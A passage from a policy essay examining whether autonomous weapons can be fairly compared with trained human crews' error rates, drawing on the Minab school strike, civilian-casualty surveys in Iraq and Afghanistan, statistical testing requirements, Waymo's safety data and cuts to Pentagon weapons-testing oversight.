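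The strike on the Iranian school is better evidence about haste and misplaced trust than about the accuracy of software. An American analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Some personnel expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence, and it didn't. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school, and Palantir has said that it is not responsible for the underlying data.

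A weapon's error rate, like a human reviewer's, may hold only at the pace officials tested. A drone with a 2% error rate over 100 carefully planned attacks might have a 3% rate over 1,000 hurried ones, because planners have less time to check where it is going.

### Correlated failure

If 1,000 drones run the same software, a new kind of camouflage that fools one may fool all of them. This needn't change the average number of mistakes, but it can make the number on any given day much harder to predict.

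Let *N* be the number of attacks, *p* the chance that each goes wrong, and *r* the correlation between the errors in any two attacks. A correlation of zero means that a mistake in one attack tells us nothing about the others, and a correlation of one means that they all go right or wrong together. The variance in the number of errors is:

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

Each attack contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, plus *rp*(1 − *p*) for its correlation with each of the *N* − 1 others. The effect of correlation therefore grows quickly as the number of attacks rises.

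For 1,000 attacks with a 2% error rate, the expected number of errors is 20, whether or not the errors are correlated. If they are independent, the standard deviation is about 4.4, so the total will usually be between 11 and 29. With a correlation of only 0.05 between attacks, the standard deviation rises to about 32.

Such a correlation could arise if the enemy sometimes does something that confuses the software. Suppose the software errs in 1% of attacks on nine days out of ten, and in 11% on the tenth, when the enemy confuses it. With 1,000 attacks a day, there would be about 10 mistakes on each normal day and 110 on the bad one. The average is still 20 a day, but an army that had seen only the normal days would think the error rate was half what it is.

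Errors concentrated on a few days can do more harm than the same number spread evenly. A sudden disaster may overwhelm local hospitals, or provoke another country into joining the war if the targets include its embassy or troops. One could still argue that only the average should matter, since 200 deaths over ten days are equally bad however they are distributed, and a family on the road who don't know which days are more dangerous may face the same risk in both cases.

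People make correlated mistakes too. Crews share training, maps and intelligence, and every crew that relied on the Belgrade map could have bombed the embassy. Copies of one program probably have more in common than different crews do, but that needs to be measured, and the 0.05 above is only an illustration.

Patriot batteries shared a weakness of this kind. Hawley reports that a series of tests had shown that the system's automated logic could misclassify aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not cover it. Instead, the Army's air defence culture encouraged crews to trust the system "without question". Two shootdowns are far too few to estimate a correlation, but after the first, the crews of every other battery using the same logic had reason to be cautious.

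One advantage of software is that engineers can correct a shared fault in every copy once they understand it, whereas retraining hundreds of crews could take months. The benefit depends on finding the fault before the drones make many more attacks. The Hindustan Times reports that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school in Minab. At more than 1,000 targets a day, another 125 attacks could take place in three hours.

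### Weighting harm and capping the total

Congress could still keep the comparison with trained operators, but give more weight to mistakes that kill more people and limit the total harm a weapon may do before someone reviews it. These changes would answer much of the objection about severity and volume, but they would require several decisions that Slotkin's bill leaves open.

Congress would have to define the harm. A count of civilian deaths is the simplest measure, but it ignores injuries, destroyed hospitals and deaths of friendly troops, such as the three airmen in 2003. The count also depends on who decides which victims were civilians. After a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, Central Command reported that 16 fighters and four civilians had died. Hathaway and Khan recount that the command did not classify another 60 dead as civilians, partly because women and children in the Islamic State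 sometimes took up arms. The strike could therefore have killed anywhere from four to 64 civilians.

The law would also need to specify a denominator. Harm per attack favours a weapon that makes many small attacks, and harm per day favours one that the army seldom uses. Harm per military objective achieved comes closest to what a commander must weigh, since it accounts for a drone needing three attacks to do what a crew does in one. But it is also the easiest to manipulate, because the armed forces decide what counts as an objective.

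The law would also have to specify whether a cap applies to one drone, to every copy of its software or to a whole campaign. For correlated failures it should cover every copy, since grounding one drone leaves the same fault in the other 999. The law would then have to specify what happens when the weapon reaches the cap. If the weapon must stop at once, an enemy could try to disable it by placing civilians near targets. If the defence secretary can raise the cap, the cap may not protect anyone.

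Commanders might also mistake a cap for an allowance. If the limit were 20 civilian deaths and a drone had caused five, that would not make 15 more acceptable. Humanitarian law would still apply to each attack, and would forbid even the first attack of a campaign if it was likely to cause excessive harm.

Capping attacks would probably be easier than capping deaths, because investigators may need weeks or years to establish who died. Slotkin's notice to Congress could include a maximum number of attacks before a review, alongside the period and area of use. In the example with one bad day in ten, the first 50 attacks would usually include at most one mistake on a normal day, but five or six on the bad day. A pause after 50 attacks could therefore reveal the problem before the drones made the other 950, if someone could recognise the mistakes that quickly.

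## Whether a reliable human error rate exists

Even if Congress settled what an error is, it would still need an error rate for human crews. Slotkin's U.S. Senate bill presupposes that one exists, since it compares the weapon with the "documented error rate" of trained operators, but it does not define "documented". Training course scores, simulator counts, one squadron's accident reports and a study of a war that ended ten years ago are all documented. The bill does not specify which of these the defence secretary may use, how recent the record must be or who must have compiled it.

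The test also compares a probability with a count of recorded errors. The secretary certifies an estimate of how often the weapon will actually go wrong, but uses only recorded errors for the crews. Testers can catch nearly every mistake the drone makes in a trial, while a crew's mistake in a real attack is recorded only if someone discovers and reports it.

### Maven's early tests

Apart from Murray's flash cards, the best-known public comparison of people and software at recognising military targets comes from early tests of Maven. Just Security reports that human analysts correctly identified tanks 84% of the time and the software 60%, though the software's rate fell to 30% in snow. Unlike Murray's figures, which seemed to favour the machine, these favour the analysts.

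These figures are also out of date. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the military was using Maven in every regional command by March 2026. No accuracy figure from later tests seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the software has since become more accurate than the analysts.

Even when the figures were new, 84% was an incomplete baseline. If it is the share of real tanks that the analysts recognised, then, like Murray's figures, it leaves out the rate of false alarms, such as mistaking a bus for a tank. Just Security also gives no human figure for snow. People presumably recognise fewer tanks in snow too, so comparing the software's 30% with the analysts' 84% would break the bill's requirement of "equivalent conditions". The analysts were also only identifying objects, not deciding whether to attack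 them.

### A house-to-house survey in Iraq

Records from real wars cover the decision to attack, but they can be badly incomplete. Democracy Now! (2017) reported that the American-led coalition against Islamic State had counted civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited three areas that Iraqi forces had retaken and found civilian deaths in about one airstrike in five, 31 times the official rate.

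They explained their method to Airwars, the monitoring group. They went through each area street by street and used satellite images to make sure they had not missed any destroyed buildings. They left out damage from other causes, such as houses people demolished in revenge after Islamic State left. This gave them 103 airstrikes, and Khan visited every site. They interviewed hundreds of witnesses, dug through rubble for bomb fragments and signs of Islamic State fighters, and checked each allegation with health officials, security forces or local administrators.

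Khan and Gopal found 75 civilian deaths, and the coalition had acknowledged none of them. Twenty-one came from strikes within 50 metres of a strike in the coalition's logs. Some of the 103 strikes may have been the Iraqi air force's, but Khan said the rate was about the same for those the two could identify as the coalition's.

The survey could understate the rate for the whole campaign. It did not include West Mosul, where civilian casualties rose sharply. Gopal thinks strikes in the surveyed areas may have been more accurate than in Anbar province, because a large local tribe supplied the coalition with informants. The families of Islamic State members had fled or were in camps, so the survey also missed any children they had lost. But three areas of heavy fighting are not a random sample of Iraq. The survey is strong evidence that the official count was far too low, but weaker evidence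 that the true rate was one in five everywhere.

Neither figure is an error rate in Slotkin's sense, because civilians can die in an attack that goes as the commander intended. Khan told PBS that 20 of the 103 strikes were civilian casualty incidents, and that about half of these had no discernible target nearby. Those ten or so look like mistakes about what the building was, and would make up roughly 10% of the 103 strikes, not counting any mistaken strikes on empty buildings.

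### Misidentification in Afghanistan

Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan during the war. He has had better access to military records than most journalists, and he found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted there (CNA, 2018). The military had assumed that civilians were usually hurt because they were near a real target.

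In 2011, American soldiers in Kunar province mistook four girls on a ridge for men, and their commander approved an attack on them. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for the previous week. The girls were cutting grass for their animals with sickles, but to the soldiers they appeared to be digging and moving rocks, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over her back. The soldiers took them for men because they weren't wearing headscarves, which they had taken off to carry the grass.

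Lewis's finding explains why civilians were hurt, but it is not an error rate. If half of all civilian casualties come from misidentification, crews could be misidentifying targets in one attack in 20 or one in 2,000. His figure for friendly fire in Iraq in 2003, 19 of 109 American casualties, has the same problem. To get a rate, we would also need to know how many times soldiers could have made the mistake.

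*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) defines a rate, the number of strikes that harm civilians divided by the total number of strikes. CNA used measures like this to follow monthly trends for the international force in Afghanistan. But American and allied forces began tracking civilian harm there in late 2008 to counter outside allegations, and only later used the records to learn from mistakes. Lewis and Ilachinski acknowledge that the tracking was far from perfect, and CNA periodically corrected the database. The database would presumably not include a strike that hit the wrong house but hurt nobody.

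It can also be hard to decide whose error a misidentification was. In February 2010 a Predator drone followed a group of vehicles in Uruzgan province for hours. Imagery analysts at another site reported that children were present. The drone's crew relayed information to the American team on the ground, but described the vehicles in more threatening terms and did not pass on the report of children. The ground team called in helicopters, which fired on the convoy and caused 23 civilian casualties.

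The Pentagon might record this as a correct identification if it measured only the analysts, but as a terrible mistake if it measured everyone involved. A drone that finds and attacks targets on its own would replace most of these people, so the whole team seems the fairer comparison. But a department that wanted the lowest or highest human error rate could get it by choosing which part of the team to measure.

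### How a mistake enters the record

A military can also record a mistake as a success. In September 2015 the coalition bombed Basim Razzo's home and his brother's house next door, killing Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. It had filmed the site with drones beforehand and classed it internally as an Islamic State headquarters. The coalition was so sure of the result that it posted a video of the attack online. Khan and Gopal regarded this strike as a best-case scenario for the coalition's methods, because the coalition had weeks to plan it and most strikes get far less attention.

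An American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first said it had stopped an Islamic State car bomb, but admitted a mistake within three weeks. By then reporters had investigated the attack themselves, including Christoph Koettl, who worked on the New York Times's first story about it, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. If the drone had hit the same car on a remote road, the attack might still be recorded as a success.

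By the summer, the Pentagon had still not published a finding on the 2026 strike on the Minab school. Even an official finding of error would not settle whether to count it as a human or a machine error. People approved the strike, so it seems to count as human error, but the Pentagon's internal inquiry reportedly put part of the blame on dependence on AI. Counting it as human error would raise the human error rate, making it easier for the next autonomous weapon to meet a standard based on that rate, even if people made the mistake partly because they trusted software.

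Investigators may also repeat the original mistake. Hathaway and Khan list over-reliance on inadequate video footage among the faults in the military's investigations of civilian casualties. If children were indoors before the attack and so did not appear in the footage, watching it again will not reveal them. Khan obtained the military's assessments through freedom of information requests, according to Utrecht University. Outsiders will find it much harder to check for such faults if the human rate is in a classified annex, as Slotkin's bill allows.

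### How the record changes the standard

Undercounting human errors makes the standard harder for a machine to meet. Suppose a drone would kill civilians in 5% of its strikes in the areas that Khan and Gopal surveyed. If their survey is right, using the drone instead of the aircraft that attacked there would have reduced the strikes that killed civilians from about 19 in every 100 to five. But compared with the coalition's figure of one in 157, the drone would look almost eight times worse and would fail the standard.

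Supporters of autonomous weapons therefore have a strong reason to want better investigations of human crews, because a military that doesn't look for its crews' mistakes can't show that a machine makes fewer. The undercount of human errors would matter less if the same investigators examined human and autonomous attacks with the same effort, but a machine's first error figures would have to come from trials.

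A department could lower the standard by choosing a poor human record as the benchmark. Lewis studied military data from mid-2010 to mid-2011 and found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times as likely to harm civilians as strikes by manned aircraft. Common Dreams (2013) pointed out that the finding seemed to undermine President Obama's claim that conventional airpower was less precise than drones.

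The drones had good cameras and small weapons. Lewis blamed the way people used them, including a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing. He also cautioned that the result was specific to that period and those operations.

Both the drone crews and the pilots were trained operators who attacked targets from the air. Suppose pilots harmed civilians in 1% of their strikes and drone crews in 10%. An autonomous drone that harmed civilians in 9% of its strikes would meet a standard based on the crews, but would fall far short of one based on the pilots. The bill's phrase "equivalent functions" might mean the drone crews, since the new weapon is also a drone, but their high rate came largely from a badly organised operation. A fairer law would compare the weapon with the best practicable way for people to carry out the mission.

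### Rates that depend on orders

Human error rates can also change quickly without any change in how well crews see or think. In Iraq, US forces caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005 when they fired on seemingly threatening people or vehicles at checkpoints and during convoys. The number fell significantly after the military changed its tactics. In Afghanistan, Lewis and Ilachinski credit new guidance on airstrikes and checkpoints, among other measures, with reducing civilian harm by 20% in the first year. The rate of harm per operation also fell where they could measure it.

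Orders that seem sensible can raise the rate. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few of the shots had hurt civilians. But soldiers then had fewer ways to warn an approaching driver, and civilian harm increased overall.

Looser rules may have had a larger effect in Mosul. In December 2016 the coalition let more commanders call in airstrikes. Khan and Gopal compared neighbourhoods in East Mosul before and after the change, and Gopal said the difference within 15 days was "like night and day". He acknowledged that the pace and phase of the battle also matter, so we can't attribute all of the difference to the new rules. The 103 strikes in their sample all came before the change, so even a perfect survey from that autumn would have been out of date by January.

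If the human error rate depends partly on orders, the department that has to meet the standard partly controls it. A secretary who loosened the rules for human crews would probably raise their error rate, and a drone that had failed the test could then pass, even if the secretary did not intend this. To prevent this, Congress could require the human error rate to come from crews under rules at least as strict as those for the drone.

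Fatigue probably also affects how often soldiers make mistakes, and so does what they expect to see, as in Kunar. But published casualty counts do not seem to separate tired crews from rested ones, so nobody could use them to set a military equivalent of Britain's "careful and competent driver" standard.

### Operators who come to rely on AI

The human error rate may also change as crews get used to software. A targeting analyst who checks Maven's suggestions all day gets less practice at finding tanks alone. Suppose unaided crews attack the wrong target 3% of the time today and an autonomous drone does so 4% of the time, so the drone fails the standard. If the crews' unaided error rate rises to 5% after five years of working mostly with AI, the same drone will pass without having improved.

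Kelly and the Republican senator Tom Cotton want the Pentagon to study this loss of skill. Their bill, the *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require an assessment to begin by 1 August 2027. Researchers would have to measure how well people do a task before they start using AI, during routine use and after losing access to it, and how long they take to recover their skills. They would also have to compare regular users of AI with people who do equivalent work without it. A first report would be due within a year of the bill becoming law, and results from longer studies within three years.

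The bill is about readiness for war, particularly when an enemy has disabled the software, and it doesn't set a standard for autonomous weapons. Still, its measurements would be useful for Slotkin's test because they would show whether the human baseline was changing. The Pentagon would have to take them soon, since Maven is already in every regional command and people in some jobs may have little recent experience of working without it.

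Congress could fix the baseline at the error rate crews had before they adopted AI. A later decline in human skill would then not lower the standard for the machine, but the baseline would become less relevant as enemies changed their vehicles and tactics. It might be better to keep some crews in regular practice without the software and measure their error rate each year. The armed forces have a reason to do this anyway, because they need people who can work when the software fails.

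AI also changes how fast people work. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. She thinks the ability to verify its output is quietly eroding. A human error rate measured in 2026 could therefore reflect people who had too little time to check, even if the official record described them only as trained operators.

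### Measuring crews in controlled trials

Defenders of the human-parity standard can reply that the Pentagon can create a baseline in trials, without a combat record. It did something similar after friendly fire caused a significant share of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War, when it set up a test programme on how forces identify one another. CNA reconstructed simulated friendly-fire incidents from the programme's live exercises and, according to Lewis and Ilachinski, found several things that nobody had identified before.

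Trials would solve many of the problems with combat records. Testers know what every vehicle is, so they can count every mistake. They can show a crew and a drone the same road in the same light, and record near misses as well as wrongful attacks. They can also test crews after a full night's sleep and again after 18 hours awake, or give the same crew stricter and looser rules. For a task such as recognising tanks in open country, this could produce a human error rate reliable enough to use.

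A realistic trial for a village would be harder to design. Its planners can include only the civilian behaviour they think of, and few would have thought of girls carrying grass in their headscarves. Friendly fire is also an easier problem, as Lewis notes, because friendly units can share their positions, whereas farmers can't.

A trial that starts when a vehicle appears on a screen leaves out mistakes made earlier. It would not have caught the outdated information about the Minab school unless the testers had included the database and the people who maintained it. Civilians may also be out of sight. Lewis and Ilachinski found that people or vehicles moving unnoticed into the target area were a leading cause of civilian harm in recent American operations. They also describe families hiding in buildings in areas of heavy fighting.

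The crew in a trial also knows that nobody will die. Real danger might make the crew fire too soon, and a real enemy might fool the drone in ways the testers had not tried. The trial could still show which was better if combat worsened both error rates equally, but there is no obvious reason why fear should affect the crew exactly as much as deception affects the drone.

The Pentagon could check its trials against real attacks. It could choose past strikes by human crews at random, including ones it believed had succeeded, and send investigators to the sites as Khan and Gopal did. If crews made mistakes in 3% of trials but 10% of the strikes, the trial figure would be too low to serve as the human baseline. Lewis recommended that governments compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people, and he thinks such analysis could become standard practice.

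Such work needs money and staff, and the Pentagon has been cutting both. It has cut back civilian-harm investigations, and its latest budget request would reduce funding for the office that oversees weapons trials by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Meanwhile, the Senate committee's defence bill would make that office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions.

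## Whether testing can show that a machine matches a human

Even if the Pentagon had a good record of how often crews attack the wrong vehicle, it would have to show that a drone does so no more often. Testers can only estimate the drone's true error rate from its mistakes in a limited number of trials. A drone that makes no mistakes in 20 trials may have a very low error rate, or it may have been lucky.

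### How many trials it takes

If a drone errs with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, its chance of completing *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A drone with a 10% error rate has about a 12% chance of completing 20 trials without an error, so 20 error-free trials are weak evidence that a drone's error rate is below 10%.

Testers usually rule out an error rate only if a machine with that rate would do at least as well as the tested machine less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is called the 95% upper bound. After *n* trials with no errors, it is about 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ is close to 0.05 when *n* is large. If the machine makes errors, testers need more trials to reach the same bound.

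| Errors during the trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 2% | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 150 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 240 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 310 | About 6,300 |

A drone with a true error rate of 1%, half the 2% limit, has about a 22% chance of completing 150 trials without a mistake. Testers who allow no mistakes would therefore reject most such drones. To avoid this, they need a longer test that allows a few.

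The crews' error rate is uncertain too. If crews make four mistakes in 200 trials, their observed rate is 2%, but the result is consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 5%. Suppose the true rate is 0.8% and the defence secretary uses the observed 2% as the standard. A drone that errs 1.6% of the time would meet that standard, although it errs twice as often as the crews.

### A non-inferiority test

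No finite number of trials can prove that two error rates are exactly equal. Researchers who want to show that a new method is about as good as an old one usually run a non-inferiority test to check whether the new method is worse by no more than a stated margin. Suppose human crews have a true error rate of 2% and the margin is one percentage point. Testers want a drone with a true error rate of 3% to pass only 2.5% of the time (the significance level), and a drone with a true error rate of 2% to pass 80% of the time (the power).

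Let *c* be the crews' true rate, *d* the drone's and *m* the margin. The number of trials needed on each side is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*c*(1 − *c*) + *d*(1 − *d*)] / (*m* + *c* − *d*)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With these figures, the test needs about 3,100 trials for the crews and another 3,100 for the drone. If the crews made about 62 mistakes, as we would expect, the drone would pass if it made no more than about 70.

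| Crews' true rate | Drone's true rate | Margin | Trials on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 1 point | 3,100 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.5 points | 12,300 |
| 2% | 1% | 1 point | 580 |
| 2% | 1% | None | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05 points | 63,000 |

A margin of one percentage point could allow a drone to pass even if it makes 50% more mistakes than the crews. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. A drone that is much better than the crews needs far fewer trials to pass, which gives developers a practical reason to aim for more than parity.

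Slotkin's bill requires the drone's error probability not to exceed the crews' rate, so it allows no margin, and it doesn't specify how confident the secretary must be. If testers applied the usual 2.5% significance level with no margin, a drone exactly as good as the crews would pass only 2.5% of the time, however many trials they ran. The secretary could instead compare the two observed error rates. But if crews err 2% of the time, a drone that errs 3% of the time would still match or beat them in about three out of ten comparisons, with 200 trials for the drone and 200 for the crews. Just Security notes that the Senate bills generally give little guidance on what successful testing should demonstrate.

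Testers need fewer vehicles if they show the same ones to the crews and the drone. If half of each side's mistakes are on vehicles that both get wrong, about 1,600 vehicles would be enough instead of 3,100. All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent. Flying past the same ten trucks 310 times would produce 3,100 results, but they would provide much less information than results from 3,100 different trucks.

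### Equivalent conditions

The test in Slotkin's bill compares performance "under equivalent conditions", and an error rate from one set of conditions may not hold in another. If an air force wanted to use the drone in four kinds of terrain and three kinds of weather, both by day and at night, there would be 24 combinations to test. Showing parity in each, at 3,100 trials a side, would take about 74,000 trials for the drone and as many for the crews. Testers could pool the results, but a good average could hide a dangerous error rate in some conditions, such as the snow in which Maven did badly.

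Training the software in many places is not enough. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon trained on varied landscapes, including tropical ones, but field-tested only in temperate Europe. Engineers who keep adjusting it to do well in those tests may make it worse in the tropics. This problem, called overfitting, is familiar to people who build such software. For the same reason, engineers shouldn't see the images that testers will use for the final comparison.

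Sometimes there may be no equivalent human record. A remote crew can't choose targets if the enemy has jammed its link, so it has no error rate under those conditions. The Pentagon would have to compare an autonomous drone with a pilot in an aircraft or with the same crew with a working link, and neither seems quite equivalent.

A trial estimates how often the drone errs on the vehicles the testers chose, but an enemy will look for vehicles that confuse it. If the drone usually ignores army trucks with hay on top, the enemy will put hay on more of its trucks once it notices. If the air force responds by letting the drone fire when it is less certain, real farm trucks will be in greater danger. The drone's record from before the change would then be of little use for estimating how often it misses army trucks or fires on farm trucks.

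Human crews would face the same trick, so a fair trial should try to fool them too. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would at least require an independent team to attack the weapon's weaknesses. Such a team can show that a trick works but not how often an enemy will use it, so its findings can help in fixing the weapon but can't be turned into an error rate.

**Software updates.** An update that reduces mistakes overall may still make the drone worse at recognising tractors, so strictly, each new version needs its own trials. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that Directive 3000.09 calls for review after updates but doesn't define a "substantial" update. Slotkin's bill has the same problem, since whether it requires a new notice to Congress depends on whether the modified system will "substantially differ". The Pentagon could repeat a few hundred old trials after a small update, which might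 catch a large decline in performance but would easily miss an increase in errors from 2% to 3%.

If a confusing situation arises once in 10,000 vehicles, a trial with 3,100 vehicles has about a 73% chance of never including it. That situation might be a dangerous one, such as a school bus that resembles a troop carrier from above. People also handle some rare cases badly, as the soldiers in Kunar did, but a trial can't show whether people or software handle such a case better if the case never comes up.

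### What self-driving cars can show

Self-driving cars offer the best-measured comparison between machines and people doing the same dangerous task. In 2016 the research organisation RAND estimated how many miles such cars would need to drive to demonstrate their safety. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that American drivers have about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would have to drive between about 210 and 270 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower than theirs.

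Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company says this is still not enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes in the areas where it operates, so it does not report one. The evidence is much stronger for less severe crashes because they happen more often.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles, over which the rate of serious-injury crashes was 85% lower than the human benchmark. Kusano and colleagues built the benchmarks from police-reported crashes and state mileage data, and divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

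Waymo's newer self-reported figures show 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The serious-injury result implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. An estimate based on so few crashes is imprecise, but if the benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably at least 85%.

A perfect record in a single city can mean little. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes over 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area. At the benchmark rate there of 0.22 per million miles, human drivers would have had about two. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would still have had about a 15% chance of recording none.

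Waymo's results in Atlanta are also evidence that performance can hold up in a new place. The company reported 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over its first 5.4 million miles there, a statistically significant difference. However, none of the cities where it now operates gets much snow.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

The comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers is much better than anything available for weapons, but it still depends on many choices about the data. Waymo must report even trivial collisions, while people often don't report theirs, so the company adjusts the human benchmark to include the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, which is still large. It would be much harder to correct a comparison in which the human record was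 as incomplete as the coalition's count of civilian deaths in Iraq.

A comparison can also mislead if it counts crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for the machine. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then their cars collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A self-driving car that crashes once in 100 miles is no worse than either of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if it were compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles.

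Waymo's main benchmark includes all drivers, drunk or sober, on the kinds of road it uses. Insurance claims also allow a comparison with drivers of the newest vehicles, a somewhat better group. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts. A sober, attentive driver might be a fairer benchmark, but Waymo says nobody has reliable data on how many miles such people drive.

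An independent analysis by Teoh and colleagues supports the general result. As reported in Jang (2026), *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, it found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. Jang's paper compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, rather than how often they crash, and identifies further problems in the federal data.

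Driverless taxis often travel empty, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. In the crashes Jang compared, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66% of those involving human drivers. For driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on having passengers, are down by a similar amount. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that empty cars have no effect.

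A count of crashes that required a tow exaggerates how serious driverless cars' crashes are, because companies tow a car that can't resume its trip even if it has little damage. Similar problems could bias a weapons trial for or against the machine. If a drone recorded every near miss and a crew reported only the ones it noticed, for example, the drone could look worse even if it performed just as well.

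Safety results for one company's driverless cars don't carry over to another's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless ride-hailing cars in San Francisco with people driving for Uber and similar services. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, while Cruise's crashed considerably more often.

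### Why war offers no such record

In Small Wars Journal, Wesley and Poynton cite Waymo's 56.7 million miles of driving in their defence of autonomous weapons. They acknowledge that "war is not transportation" and conclude only that we eventually judge machines by how they perform under defined conditions. That seems right for cars, but evidence of how weapons perform is hard to collect.

Waymo gathered most of its evidence by carrying passengers on streets where people drive every day, under a rule that required it to report its crashes. An autonomous drone could build a comparable record only by attacking people. If it had a 2% error rate, 3,100 attacks would include about 62 wrongful ones. The war might also end, or move from a desert to a city, before anyone had enough results. The people who know what the drone hit may be dead or behind enemy lines.

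Even self-driving cars were approved before they had a safety record. Waymo decides whether to release new software using what it calls a safety case, a structured argument supported by tests, and uses crash data to check safety afterwards. It combines crashes from many software versions because dividing the miles among them would leave too few to compare. A 95% reduction across all versions therefore doesn't show exactly how safe the latest one is, though recent miles count for more because the fleet has grown. Slotkin's bill is stricter in one respect, since it would require the Pentagon to compare the weapon with humans before the secretary fields it.

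### The Pentagon's capacity to test

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered sharp cuts to the independent office that oversees the Pentagon's weapons trials, reducing it to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, 2025). He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

The office previously had 126 authorised civilian positions, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Hegseth also ended its contractor support within seven days and expected the changes to save $300 million a year. Staffing recovered slightly, to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed testing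 or cancellation.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects of the staff losses. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to assess, sometimes in fields they didn't know. They thought this increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented problems. GAO did not identify any case of this happening.

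Two of their findings are especially relevant to autonomous weapons. The office had lost expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming, so it may be less able to judge whether a trial against a deceptive enemy was realistic. It also oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, and staff worried that the armed services could use that route to avoid some operational tests. The Pentagon designed the route to field equipment quickly, so a new drone might well take it.

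The public can now see less of the office's test results. On 30 July 2026 the office restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said it did so because adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. That risk is plausible, but Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish the annual reports it sends to Congress. The article also reports that two Democratic members of Congress have demanded an explanation from Hegseth, and it puts the cut in the office's budget at nearly 80%.

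Good testing is still possible, since the armed services run many tests themselves. But a comparison that requires thousands of trials, repeated after important updates, would depend heavily on the people who want the weapon, with fewer independent staff to check their work.

### Simulation, staged fielding and narrow missions

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that few industries prove safety only by counting failures in real use. The Pentagon could run most trials in computer simulations, introduce the weapon in stages, and limit it to missions that are easier to test, all of which would help to different degrees.

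Simulation works well for producing rare and dangerous cases. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The Pentagon could similarly reconstruct attacks such as the one in Kunar and vary the light, the clothing and the tools people carried.

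A simulation can give a precise but wrong error rate. If the programmers misunderstand how a covered load of hay appears to the drone's sensors, running the simulation a million times won't correct the mistake. They also need to know how common each case is. Suppose the drone mistakes 20% of farm trucks with covered loads for army trucks, but only 0.5% of other farm trucks. If 2% of farm trucks have covered loads, the drone's overall error rate for farm trucks is 0.9%. At harvest time, when 10% have covered loads, the rate rises to 2.5%, and the drone would no longer meet a 2% standard.

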